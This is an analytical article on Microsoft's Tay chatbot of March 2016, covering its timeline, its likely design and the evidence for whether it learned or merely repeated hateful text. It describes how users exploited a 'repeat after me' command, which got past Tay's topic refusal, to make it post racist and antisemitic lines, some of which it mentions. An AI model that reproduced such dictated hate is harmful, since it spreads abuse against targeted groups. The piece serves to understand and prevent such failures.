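# What Microsoft's Tay learned and what it only repeated in 2016

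## What Tay was and what happened on 23 and 24 March 2016

Tay was a chatbot, a program that converses in text. Microsoft put it on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later. In that time, its Twitter account posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust. One of the tweets Microsoft later deleted was a call for genocide, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016).

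Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing team built Tay. They aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom Microsoft called "the dominant users of mobile social chat services in the U.S." on Tay's website, as quoted by Snopes. The bot had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl, so most people who wrote about it used "she". Its official purpose was research into "conversational understanding", but Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led its development, said in an interview for BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Introduces Tay*, "It's really designed to be entertainment."

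People could reach Tay through public tweets, private messages on Twitter, and the chat apps Kik and GroupMe, as Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay is an AI chat bot with 'zero chill'* (2016) explained on launch day. *Tay AI*, on the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, records that the bot also had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but never answered anyone there. On command, it could tell jokes and stories, play games, give horoscopes and comment on photos (The Next Web, 2016). When a user sent a picture of a face, Tay circled the face and wrote a message over it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* includes an example with a photo of Donald Trump. Tay also played a "repeat after me" game, posting back more or less whatever the user had typed.

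BuzzFeed's launch-day reporter had access to Tay for a week before its public release. Tay answered every message, sometimes aptly and sometimes not. It replied "The fomo is so real" to a complaint about the fear of missing out, and "true and not true" to a question about what people should know about Tay. It won a round of the guessing game Two Truths and a Lie, but in group chats it could not tell who was talking to whom.

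Microsoft's public account of how it made Tay was three sentences on the website, which OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* reproduced. The company said it had built Tay by "mining relevant public data" and by using AI together with "editorial developed by a staff including improvisational comedians". The main source was anonymised public data, which the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Microsoft did not say which public data it used or what the cleaning removed. BuzzFeed's reporter was only slightly more specific, describing the source as the web chatter of some 18-to-24-year-olds. If the data was thoroughly cleaned, Tay's hateful text should have come from somewhere other than the data collected before launch, but no outsider could check the cleaning because Microsoft had not released the data.

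The same website carried the sentence that reporters would quote most: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Doug Dawson, a Microsoft spokesman, said something similar when Slate asked whether a verified Microsoft account might be sending the wrong messages. *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot for Millennials Is Hilariously Inappropriate* (2016) quotes him as saying, "She's going to get smarter the more she talks to you ..." Microsoft expected a good start and hoped Tay would repeat the success of XiaoIce, its older chatbot, which was already talking to 15 million people in China, according to *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016).

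### From the first tweet to the last

Tay posted its first tweet, a drawn-out "hello world" with an emoji in it, at 8:14 am US Eastern time on Wednesday 23 March. The sources that give a clock time omit the time zone, but their times are consistent. Know Your Meme gives 8:14 am, and *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from the Nigerian news site TechCabal, gives 1:14 pm, which is the same minute in Lagos. The tweet's ID, which encodes when it was posted, corresponds to 12:14 UTC, also the same minute.

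The coverage was friendly for some hours. Vanian's article in *Fortune*, timestamped 2:46 pm Eastern, described a sarcastic bot that joked about its creators and showed a fondness for marijuana, and reported nothing worse. The trouble may already have begun by then. According to Know Your Meme, a post at around 2 pm pointed users of /pol/, the "politically incorrect" message board of the anonymous forum 4chan, to the bot. (The entry labels the time "E.S.T.", but the East Coast had moved to daylight time ten days earlier, so the post may have gone up at around 3 pm daylight time.) Screenshots of people's exchanges with Tay appeared on the board almost at once.

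The contemporary reports give no clock time for the first offensive tweet. The time bears on the cause, because a forum thread that opened at two could not have prompted a hateful reply at noon. Newspaper copies of two offensive replies are dated 23 March. One linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler, and the other seemed to endorse Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for its harassment of women in the video game world. The first offensive tweets were therefore posted on launch day, most likely in the afternoon. That time is an inference from Know Your Meme's account of the thread and from the early articles, which don't mention offensive tweets.

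By the end of the day, Tay was also sending nearly identical replies to different people who asked about Gamergate, all now hostile to it. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had started to step in.

Just past midnight on Thursday 24 March, the account posted its farewell: "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) and Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* both give this time. Sixteen hours after 8:14 am is 12:14 am, so this must be midnight Eastern, and the 16 hours that later accounts repeat is consistent with that.

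It is less clear when Microsoft began deleting tweets. Know Your Meme says the company removed them throughout the launch day, but all the deletions with a recorded time happened the following morning, after the bot had gone quiet. The Verge reported that the clean-up started on Thursday morning, and updated its article at 6:50 am Eastern to mention it. Journalists at The Washington Post noticed that the Gervais tweet had disappeared while they were writing their article, which was published at 10:08 am. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To "Coordinated Effort" By Users* found several of the offensive tweets still online at 10 am Pacific (1 pm Eastern). The worst tweets were therefore public for many hours, long enough for people to save them. By 31 March, after Microsoft had apologized and the bot had briefly returned by accident, Snopes found the account closed to outside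 readers. Since then, the public record has consisted of screenshots and whatever newspapers copied.

The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets from Tay. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) gave the same figure and reported more than 50,000 followers. A later account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of AI failures), gives more than 95,000 tweets. Over 16 hours, 96,000 tweets is 100 a minute. No editorial staff could have written or approved replies at that rate, so software chose nearly all of them, regardless of what staff prepared beforehand or changed during the day. The total leaves out Tay's private messages and its conversations on Kik and GroupMe.

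It is unknown what share of the 96,000 tweets were offensive; the later account says only "a troubling percentage". Quartz found most of the harmless tweets funny, though confusing and often irrelevant. The bot kept asking people for selfies and told everyone that it loved them. Screenshots reached the newspapers because they were shocking, so they are weak evidence of what a typical user saw.

### Where a chatbot's words came from in 2016

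Chatbot developers of the time had three methods for producing a reply, and a single product could mix them.

The oldest method is the hand-written rule, which ties a kind of input to a set reply or action. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used such rules. When a user types "I am tired", a rule puts the last word into a prepared sentence and replies "Why are you tired?" A rule can also start an action, such as fetching a horoscope when the user types the word "horoscope". The output contains only what the developers wrote and, where the rule allows it, what the user has just typed. Tay's on-command tricks look like rules of this sort, and jokes by comedians would suit them well.

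Retrieval means answering a message with a stored reply. The developers first collect a large number of exchanges between people, each a message and the reply somebody gave to it. When a new message arrives, the program compares it with every stored message, usually by counting shared words and giving rare words more weight. It then posts the reply to the closest match. Suppose the user writes "do you like pineapple pizza", and the store holds two messages, "do you like jazz", with the reply "only on sundays", and "i hate pineapple pizza", with the reply "same, throw it in the sea". The first shares three common words with the question. The second shares only "pineapple" and "pizza", but these are rarer, so it scores higher. The bot posts "same, throw it in the sea", and the user takes this for the bot's own opinion of pizza.

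A person wrote every sentence that a retrieval bot can send, though perhaps years earlier and about something else. The bot can therefore easily send offensive replies that nobody intended. For example, if a user's message closely matched a stored sneer at a celebrity, the bot could post the sneer because it contained no banned word.

Generation, finally, means composing a reply word by word from a statistical model of text. The model does not keep a list of replies. From a large body of text it has estimated how probable each word is, given the message and the words of the reply so far. If the reply has got as far as "pizza is", the model might give "life" a probability of 0.2, "good" 0.1 and "tuesday" next to nothing. The program picks a word, adds it, and works out the probabilities afresh for the next position until it reaches an end marker. For a message m and a reply made up of the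 words w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(reply | m) = P(w₁ | m) × P(w₂ | m, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | m, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A bot that generates text can write a sentence that no person has written, and that sentence may be false or vile even if its parts are harmless. In 2016 such models were good at short, bland answers, but their longer ones became incoherent.

None of the methods requires the program to understand what it is talking about. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016) contrasted "slicing and dicing sentences" with building a machine that understands the world, which it described as a risky twenty-year research project. The article called for something in between, a bot with just enough knowledge to notice when a user is trying to game it. Developers can also follow any of the methods with a filter that blocks or replaces text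 containing certain words or about certain topics. Unnamed sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity.

Microsoft never published Tay's design, so the public doesn't know which of the methods it used or in what mixture. On launch day Vanian noted that the company had not named the AI techniques involved, and London declined to tell BuzzFeed's reporter how the bot got smarter, saying "That's part of the special sauce."

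Outsiders guessed at how Tay worked. Snopes wrote that the bot edited the messages it received into new sentences. Know Your Meme inferred from screenshots that it had a controlled vocabulary, which users added to during the day. Neither offers any evidence beyond the bot's output. OnMSFT noticed that Tay sometimes gave the same answer twice, which may be more informative. Stored replies would produce that effect, but so would a model that generates text by always choosing the most likely words.

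### Built before launch, changed while running

Both retrieval and generation depend on training data, which for Tay was the text that Microsoft collected before launch and used to build the bot's replies. Developers can leave a bot unchanged once they have trained it. In that case, its replies still vary because people send it different messages, but nothing one person writes affects what the bot tells the next person.

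The alternative is online learning, in which a running system changes in response to the messages it receives, so that its later replies to other people differ. Suppose one user spends the afternoon telling a bot that the moon is hollow, and that evening a stranger asks it about the moon. A bot with online learning may tell the stranger that the moon is hollow, while a frozen bot gives the answer it would have given that morning.

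A bot can seem to learn in other ways. It may keep a profile of each user, so that a conversation about the moon affects its later replies to that user only. Its makers may save conversations and use them weeks later to build a new version. Or an employee may notice the hollow-moon claim and write a rule against it.

Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter is compatible with all of these. The website added that the experience could then be more personalised "for you", and London told BuzzFeed that the bot would improve in how it "can speak to you". Both phrases suggest a profile of each user, and Tay did keep one. OnMSFT listed nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status among the details it used. Engadget reported that Microsoft might also keep users' messages for up to a year to improve the bot's abilities, which sounds like material for later versions. A company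 spokesperson told BuzzFeed that Microsoft would keep evolving the experience "based on what they are seeing as people chat with her more". Here "they" are Microsoft's employees, so the employees do the learning. No recorded Microsoft statement from before the launch says plainly that one user's message would alter the replies to another within hours.

Most reporters wrote that Twitter users had taught Tay to be offensive. The Verge's headline had Twitter teaching the bot, and BuzzFeed News wrote that the internet's invective was "absorbed into Tay's AI as part of her learning process". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* gathers 28 reports on Tay, and in the headline of one of them trolls "teach it racist statements". Microsoft encouraged this reading on the morning of 24 March, when it explained in its first statement that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Quartz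 was among the few to hesitate, calling it unclear how much Tay had "learned" and putting the word in quotation marks. Even The Verge told its readers that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed. A program that never changed could also have posted hateful things after hateful people wrote to it, so the exchanges alone don't show that users had taught Tay.

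## How to tell repeating from learning

An offensive sentence could reach Tay's timeline in four ways: dictation, training data, a hand-written rule or online learning. Only online learning would mean that users had taught the bot, but the tweet would look the same in all four cases.

In dictation, a user supplies the exact words and the bot immediately posts them back, as in the "repeat after me" game. The bot doesn't need to keep the words afterwards, and it would have posted a recipe in the same way.

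The training-data route covers words or pieces of sentences that were already in the text Microsoft collected before launch. A retrieval bot copies a whole stored reply. In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) describe Tay as a retrieval bot that stored earlier conversations, searched them and ranked the possible answers. Their source for the design is an article by the head of the XiaoIce team, so the description fits Tay only as far as Tay and XiaoIce shared a program. A commenter on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, also called it a search engine, but nobody has confirmed who the commenter was.

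A bot that generates text recombines its training data. Smerity's blog post *TayAndYou* describes Mark V. Shaney, a 1984 program that picked each word according to how often it had followed the previous words in its source text, and produced sentences such as "I spent an interesting evening recently with a grain of salt." Recombined text can also be unpleasant without any help from users. Google researchers trained a model on film and television subtitles, and when asked what was immoral, it answered, "the fact that you have a child".

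When a reply comes from a hand-written rule, its words come from staff. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that Tay had prepared replies on some sensitive subjects, among them Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Microsoft presumably wrote these to avoid offence, but a prepared line can still offend if a joke misfires or a user pairs the line with something offensive. Smerity notes that Tay had only a small number of remarks for faces in photographs, which made them easy to game. For example, a harmless compliment becomes offensive under a photo of Hitler.

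The website Ftrain attributed online learning to Tay, saying the bot copied bits of what people wrote into a database of stock phrases, which it would "later, parrot to other people". Only Microsoft could confirm that description.

Repeating can turn into learning, since a sentence that one user dictates could enter the database and come back to a stranger that evening. *Exploring Possibility Space* first asserted that this had happened with Tay, but withdrew the claim after a search found no later reply that reused dictated text.

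### Context and personal memory

Two ordinary features of chatbots look like online learning from the outside. It helps to write down what a reply depends on:

reply = F(m, c, u, θ)

Here m is the message the bot is answering, c is the conversation so far, u is whatever the bot has stored about this particular user, and θ (theta) is everything the bot uses for all users, such as stored replies, word probabilities and hand-written rules. Two people who send the same message can get different replies because c or u differs, even if θ hasn't changed since launch. In online learning, users' messages change θ.

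The conversation so far is the bot's context. Suppose a user writes ten messages praising a dictator and then asks the bot who its hero is. A bot that never learns anything may well name the dictator, because his name appears throughout the context. Smerity thought that Tay probably had a model of this type, which took in the previous tweet or tweets and produced a reply word by word. Such a bot answers hateful messages with hateful replies, but the next person starts with an empty context.

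Tay's personal memory included each user's nickname and favourite food. If a user chose an insult as a nickname, Tay would repeat it back to them. Those replies were public on Twitter, so a stranger could think Tay had come up with the insult itself.

Reporters confused repeating with learning. Walker (2016), in the magazine *Reason*, wrote that Tay's makers had programmed it to learn from its interactions, and cited Kati London's remark that "she can speak to you", which fits a bot that changes nothing but u. The AI Incident Database lists Tay's data inputs as "Twitter users' input", which does not distinguish the messages Tay answered from the text Microsoft used to build it.

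Asking the bot the same question from a new account would separate shared learning from context and personal memory. If the changed answer appears there too, the change is in θ. The new account must also be outside the original conversation. Everyone in a group chat or a Twitter thread with several people shares c, so one participant's words can appear in a reply to another even if the bot has learned nothing. Tay was bad at keeping group members apart.

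Even a change in θ is not always online learning, because Microsoft's staff could also change θ by adding a rule. Users' behaviour may have prompted the rule, but an employee chose the words.

### Checking each route

Dictation is the easiest to check for. If the user's preceding message contains the sentence word for word, nothing else is needed to explain the tweet. Some offensive exchanges are less clear. If a user asks whether some politician is a criminal and the bot replies "yes", the accusation is the user's and the bot has added one harmless word. That is not dictation as defined here, since the bot selected the "yes", but it isn't a hateful sentence of the bot's own either.

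To check whether a reply came from the training data, one can search the web for the same sentence dated before 23 March. Smerity did this for a reply that at first looked witty and found that it duplicated a response from a month earlier. He expected that most of the replies that drew attention would turn out to be near-exact repeats, but he gave no count. Longer matches are stronger evidence. Twelve unusual words in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence, but a match on a phrase as common as "i love it" proves nothing.

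Finding Tay's words in older text does not rule out dictation, because users paste old text. Neff and Nagy record that Tay complied when a user asked it to repeat a white supremacist slogan known as the "fourteen words". The slogan had circulated for decades, so a search would find it and wrongly suggest that Tay had learned it from its training data. One therefore has to read the preceding message first. A failed search is also weak evidence, because the original post may have vanished, or the bot may have put together a sentence that nobody had written, as Mark V. Shaney did. The proper check is to search the training data itself. New America argued for giving outsiders access to such data, but conceded that they might be able to identify people in it.

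If a developer wrote a reply by hand, it should appear word for word in answers to many people whose messages differ. A clear case came during Tay's accidental return on 30 March, when, according to Know Your Meme, the account sent "You are too fast, please take a rest…" to various users several times a second and put out 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described a bot that seemed to be stuck in a loop, talking to itself. A developer almost certainly wrote the sentence, because it would suit a limit on how quickly users may send messages and few people would say it in a chat. Most cases are harder, because a retrieval bot also repeats itself word for word. It helps a little to compare the messages that bring up the reply, since a rule tied to a word fires whenever that word appears, while the reply a retrieval bot gives can change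 with the rest of the message.

Online learning requires the strongest evidence. The sentence must appear first in one user's messages and later in replies to unrelated users who did not supply it, and it must not come from the training data or anything staff wrote. Know Your Meme makes a similar claim, that Tay brought up themes from /pol/ with people who had not mentioned them, but gives no example. Themes are also weaker evidence than sentences, because text collected from the web before launch may well have contained the same themes.

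A rise in the number of offensive tweets during the day would not be enough to show learning either. A bot that cannot learn might reply offensively to 1 in 10 provocations and 1 in 1,000 other messages. If 10 of the morning's 1,000 messages are provocations, it will post about two offensive replies. If a forum then discovers the bot and 500 of the next 1,000 messages are provocations, it will post about 50, even though the bot itself has not changed.

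With complete logs, it is quite practical to check whether a chatbot learned something or only repeated it. Exploring Possibility Space reprints a comment by the developer of another chatbot, which turned racist a day or two after its launch. The developer went through the logs and traced the new hatred to a single vitriolic user. The anecdote is pseudonymous, but it describes the kind of record that an account of Tay's learning would need.

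### One tweet with four histories

In an invented example, a small bot starts the day with 1,000 stored replies and answers by retrieval. At 2 pm Ann sends it the sentence "everyone from Quillford steals". At 4 pm the bot posts that sentence to Ben, who has never heard of Ann. Any of the four routes could have produced these two tweets, so they don't show on their own that Ann taught the bot to hate the people of Quillford.

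| Route | What happened | Stored replies at 4 pm | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | At 3:59 pm Ben typed "repeat after me", followed by the sentence | 1,000 | Ben's message |
| Training data | The sentence came from an old forum post and was among the 1,000 at launch; Ben asked about Quillford | 1,000 | The store as it stood at launch, or the dated forum post |
| Hand-written rule | A comedian on the staff wrote it as a joke, and a rule posts it whenever a message contains "Quillford" | 1,000 | The list of rules, with authors and dates |
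| Online learning | The bot added Ann's sentence to its store at 2 pm; Ben asked about Quillford | 1,001 | The log entry for reply 1,001, with Ann's name and the time |

Ann's message affected the bot only if the bot was learning online. If it wasn't, their use of the same words need not be a great coincidence, since Ann may have read the old forum post, or she and Ben may visit the same forum.

An outsider could have narrowed this down while the bot was running. If they had asked about Quillford at 1 pm and got the sentence, they would have known that Ann had not supplied it. If the sentence came up only after 2 pm, online learning and an edit by staff would both have been plausible explanations. Nobody could run this test after Tay was shut down.

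The example also shows that a collection of shocking tweets is weak evidence of learning. Suppose the offensive sentence was in the store from the start and the bot picks its replies at random, with a 0.1% chance of choosing that sentence each time. The chance of getting it at least once in n messages is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes one half at 693 messages. A busy forum could send that many in an afternoon. Over 96,000 replies, the number of tweets reported for Tay, the bot would post the sentence about 96 times. Users who saved only those 96 would have a large collection of hateful tweets from a bot that had learned nothing.

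### What is left of the record

Applying the checks to Tay requires the users' messages and the bot's replies, in order and with timestamps. Microsoft has not published them, and there is no known complete public archive of Tay's tweets.

In April 2016, Heinz (2016) asked in *TayTweets Dataset?*, a thread on the Association of Internet Researchers mailing list, whether anyone had captured Tay's tweets. Stuart Shulman, who ran a company that gave academics access to Twitter data, searched for tweets from 23 and 24 March and found about 122,000 that mentioned Tay but none from Tay itself. He supposed that Microsoft had deleted them all, but his tool also could not reach private accounts, and Tay's was locked by then, so his search cannot show how many tweets were deleted.

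A researcher could therefore still buy the users' half of the conversation for about $100 and search it for the first person to type a sentence seen in a screenshot. The set would not include private messages or anything from Kik and GroupMe, so a sentence missing from it could still have come from a user.

Another member of the list, Cory Salveson, pointed to copies of Tay's Twitter page in the Internet Archive. The link he posted is time-stamped 02:28 UTC on 24 March (10:28 pm on 23 March in New York), well before the farewell tweet. A copy from that minute would predate the deletions Microsoft is known to have made the next morning, but it would hold few tweets. A profile page shows only the most recent few dozen, which at 100 tweets a minute cover less than a minute.

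Most of what people know of Tay comes from screenshots. Heinz shared an online album that she thought was probably the most comprehensive collection yet, but she reckoned that screenshots represent only "a fraction of a fraction" of the total. Many came from the people who had provoked the bot, who had good reason to leave out their failed attempts. Screenshots that omit the preceding message are more misleading, because dictated text then looks spontaneous. Heinz also mentioned at least one fake Tay account, so a screenshot of a tweet doesn't prove that Tay posted it.

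This weakness affects one of the central claims in the press. Business Insider, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, wrote that users had obtained "some — but not all" of the offensive comments by asking Tay to repeat them. The blog Exploring Possibility Space would not vouch for the "not all", because the article's pictures seemed to come from trolls' posts rather than Twitter threads. The blog's author then found one of the exchanges, the reply about Ricky Gervais and Hitler, in Google's cache of stored web pages, and it did not contain "repeat after me". A cached thread is much better evidence than a screenshot, since no participant chose what to include, but this one settles the matter for only one tweet.

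Some researchers did obtain larger sets of tweets. Neff and Nagy examined a sample of Tay's tweets and 1,000 tweets by other people about the bot. They studied how users perceived Tay, and expressly did not try to explain how or why it became antisocial. Mathur, Stavrakas and Singh (2016), in *Intelligence analysis of Tay Twitter bot*, analysed tweets both by Tay and to it, the combination the checks require, and used them to devise an intelligence score for chatbots.

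Two public collections might help anyone who wants to try again. *TayAITweets*, posted on the data-sharing site Hugging Face by a user called Honkware, contains between 1,000 and 10,000 entries labelled as Tay's tweets, at most about a tenth of the total. It doesn't state where they came from, so each would need checking against another source. The volunteer group Archive Team saved a running sample of all Twitter traffic, which Baylor University's *Archive Team* (2018) describes as covering 2011 to April 2018 with some months missing. Samples of this type usually held about one tweet in 100. At that rate it would contain roughly 960 of Tay's tweets, saved before anybody could delete them, but only about 10 together with the message Tay was answering (96,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). That might be enough to estimate roughly how often Tay was offensive, but hardly enough to trace a sentence from one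 user to another.

There is no known published count of the offensive tweets either, even from The Verge, whose reporter searched the timeline while much of it was still up. The total number of tweets allows a crude guess at how many Microsoft deleted. The Verge counted more than 96,000 on 24 March, and Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 for the end of April. The difference suggests that Microsoft removed about 3,000 launch-day tweets, or about 7,000 if the later total still included the 4,200 from the bot's brief return. That would be 3 to 7 per cent of the launch-day output. But the totals are rounded, another source puts the first one at 95,000, and Microsoft may have deleted harmless tweets and missed hateful ones.

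## Text that users dictated: the "repeat after me" command

Users could dictate a tweet to Tay in four messages. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who looked through Tay's threads, describes the exchange in *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016). The user wrote "repeat after me", and Tay agreed with a line like "I will do my best". The user then sent a sentence, and Tay posted the same sentence back.

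The fourth message is a separate tweet with Tay's name and picture. Readers who open the thread can see where the words came from, but those who see only the last tweet see a Microsoft account making a hateful remark to a stranger. According to Ottenheimer, users took a screenshot of that tweet and left out the rest. He compared them to people who record their own voice on a tape recorder, play it back, and announce that the machine is alive.

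The bot needs very little to play this game. In the notation used earlier (m for the message, c for the conversation so far, θ for what the bot uses with everyone), dictation comes down to one line:

reply = m, if Tay has just agreed to repeat

Tay has to remember only that it is waiting for a sentence, and that fact belongs to c. Nothing in θ has to change.

The command was very probably a rule that a developer wrote by hand, for reasons given below, but users wrote the words that Tay repeated. For Tay's prepared answers on sensitive subjects, staff wrote the words as well, so anything offensive in them came from staff.

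Users' own messages were public too, and Ottenheimer noticed that nobody had deleted them. He urged readers to ask for the whole thread whenever someone cited an objectionable tweet. That is good advice, but a thread without the command doesn't quite prove that nobody gave it, since a user could delete the request and leave Tay's reply up. Private conversations are even harder to check. Ottenheimer posted a small sample of Tay's exchanges that included direct messages, and for those, outsiders have to trust whoever supplies the image.

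The wording of a tweet sometimes hints at whether a user dictated it. *A racist machine*, from the German broadcaster DW, quotes one that starts with "Okay…" and goes on to blame Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001. The "okay" may mean that Tay was complying with a request to say the rest. But the user could also have dictated the "okay", or Tay could have been agreeing with an accusation that the user had just made.

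### A refusal, then a command

BuzzFeed News published an exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. Tay declined, saying that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then wrote "repeat after me", and Tay posted the text the user dictated. BuzzFeed said that many of the most glaring examples of Tay's offensive posts followed this pattern.

The article presents this as teaching, describing the game as a way of "manipulating" Tay into learning hate speech. But in the exchange it shows, Tay declined to discuss the subject when it had to generate its own reply, and posted the remark when the user supplied the words. Tay could have given both replies without learning anything in between.

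Tay's software may have checked whether the user was playing the repeat game before it checked for sensitive subjects. If the user was playing, it would have copied the message and stopped. Otherwise, it would have given a prepared evasive answer to a sensitive subject and looked for an ordinary reply to anything else. In that order, a remark about Jews would reach the topic check only if the user was not dictating it. A filter on every outgoing tweet would have caught the dictated sentence as well.

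The refusal may have been a lucky match rather than the result of a filter. People do write that they would rather not comment on something, and a retrieval bot could have found such a line among its stored replies. Asking Tay the same thing in ten different wordings would have helped distinguish the two, because only a topic rule should give an evasive answer nearly every time. Tay's prepared replies about Eric Garner make a rule more likely here, but one exchange isn't enough to be sure.

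It is also possible that Tay checked its outgoing tweets only for rude words, which would fit the vulgarity filters that BuzzFeed's sources mentioned. A sentence that denies the Holocaust without swearing would pass such a check.

That would not account for the slurs. In Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016), users are reported to have persuaded the bot to use racial slurs, and the reporter thought it clear that the developers had included no word filters whatever. This seems to contradict BuzzFeed's sources, but Business Insider was judging by the tweets. If Tay's filters examined the replies it chose for itself and ignored the text it copied, then an outsider looking at dictated tweets would see no sign of a filter, and the employees who said there were some would still be right. (A word list that happened to omit slurs would have the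 same effect, though it would be a strange list.)

Smerity called the repeating of users' phrases "a trivial attack vector" and was certain that a swear-word filter would have flagged most of the worst cases. That may be true of the tweets people saved, but a filter might not have stopped the people who dictated them. A determined user who controls the whole sentence can respell a banned word, or make the same point politely, and try again until the bot accepts it. Removing the command would have been easier and more effective.

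### How much of it was dictated

Four outside accounts estimate how much of Tay's offensive output came from the "repeat after me" command, with estimates ranging from "almost always" to "some". The accounts are based on different evidence.

Ottenheimer made the strongest claim and, on its face, the best supported one. He wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was "almost always" the cause, presumably of the offensive ones. On the crude estimate that Microsoft deleted 3 to 7 per cent of the launch-day output, 20,000 tweets would contain between 600 and 1,400 bad ones. That is enough to calculate a reasonable percentage, but he published no count and described the examples he posted as a "small non-random sample". He also did not explain his method. Reading 20,000 tweets at five seconds each would take 28 hours, without opening any threads, and his post appeared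 within days of the launch. He may have used a script to search for "repeat after me" in the user's preceding message, which would be a good method, but he does not mention one.

He is also not quite consistent. He writes that anyone could see that "any" objectionable statement had started with the command, but later quotes the tweet about Ricky Gervais and Hitler, which had not. He dismisses that tweet as an illogical sequence from someone who had put a lot of effort into an attack. The weaker version of the claim, that objectionable statements "almost always" started with the command, is more credible.

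After searching Tay's timeline, The Verge attributed "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying. Its article was out by the morning after the launch. Reading all 96,000 tweets at five seconds each would have taken 133 hours, so the reporter must have searched for particular words or read tweets here and there. "Many" is a fair description of what such a search finds, but it isn't an estimate of the share of nasty tweets that were copied, and the article doesn't present it as one. The Verge also listed some unpleasant replies that users had not asked Tay to repeat.

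Exploring Possibility Space quotes the Guardian as saying that Tay was "in most cases" only repeating other users' inflammatory statements. This could mean that users dictated the statements to Tay, or that Tay picked them up from some users and repeated them to others. The second claim is much more interesting, and the Guardian adds in the same sentence that AI learns from such interactions. The quotation does not indicate how many cases the newspaper had examined.

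Business Insider's "some — but not all" is the most cautious of the four. It comes from a note beside the picture of a tweet calling for genocide, which may be the most notorious tweet of the affair. The reporter adds that dictation "appears to be what happened here". The note has the same wording in *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016), an earlier version of the article that Business Insider published before Microsoft had replied to its questions.

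The updated Business Insider article adds that Tay "expressed agreement" with the fourteen words. In Neff and Nagy's account, Tay repeated that slogan at a user's request. These may have been two separate exchanges. If there was only one, Business Insider mistook a copied sentence for the bot's own view.

| Source | What it had looked at | Offensive tweets put down to dictation | Published count |
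|---|---|---|---|
| flyingpenguin | Tens of thousands of tweets, with threads | "Almost always" | None |
| The Verge | A search of the timeline on 24 March | "Many" of the nastiest | None |
| The Guardian, as quoted by Exploring Possibility Space | Not stated in the quotation | "Most cases" | None |
| Business Insider | Pictures of individual tweets, some of them from social media | "Some — but not all" | None |

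These four checks are not independent. The Verge took its Gervais example from the Guardian, and Business Insider used the same tweet. Russell Thomas, who writes Exploring Possibility Space and was then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, described the New York Times's article as a summary of the Guardian's and Business Insider's.

Estimates of how many of Tay's offensive tweets were dictated can be biased in either direction. Dictation let users choose the vilest sentence they could think of, so newspapers were probably more likely to reproduce dictated tweets than ones Tay composed. If half of 1,000 offensive tweets were dictated, and newspapers reproduced 8 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, readers would see 40 dictated tweets and 10 others. They would conclude that dictation accounted for 80 per cent of the offensive tweets, when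 it accounted for 50. Anyone who studies only the worst tweets will therefore tend to overstate dictation's share.

Screenshots that crop out the command can make dictated text look like Tay's own. Ottenheimer says he read the threads, so he is less likely than the newspapers to have made this mistake.

Ottenheimer's account also conflicts with Smerity's, in which most of the replies that drew attention were repeats of old text and the repeat command made matters worse. If users dictated almost all the offensive tweets, the training data can't also have supplied most of them, except where somebody dictated a sentence that was already in it. Ottenheimer's explanation of the offensive tweets is better supported, since he looked at the messages immediately before them, and The Verge and BuzzFeed independently found the same pattern. It seems safe to say that dictation produced a large part of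 the worst material, and probably most of it, but the evidence doesn't support a specific percentage.

### Built in or learned?

Most people who wrote about the command assumed that Microsoft had built it in. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, called it "a poorly conceived piece of programming". BuzzFeed treated it as one of Tay's "playful" functions. The gaming site Kotaku, in *Microsoft Releases AI Twitter Bot That Immediately Learns How To Be Racist*, listed repeating what people say among the things Tay was designed to do. A later account in the AI Incident Database also describes the function as built in. Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) went furthest, describing Tay's whole design as watching what people on the internet were saying and repeating it.

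These accounts describe the bot's behaviour after it had misbehaved, and they aren't evidence from inside Microsoft. Ars Technica was more careful. Its post-mortem of 26 March noted that nobody outside the company knew whether the ability was built in, learned, or some other product of complicated behaviour. Strictly speaking, nobody outside Microsoft knows now either.

The command is hard to explain as learned behavior, however. A retrieval bot could easily have learned to answer "repeat after me" with "I will do my best", because someone in its stored conversations may have said that. But it could not then have repeated a sentence the user had just made up, because that sentence would not be in those conversations.

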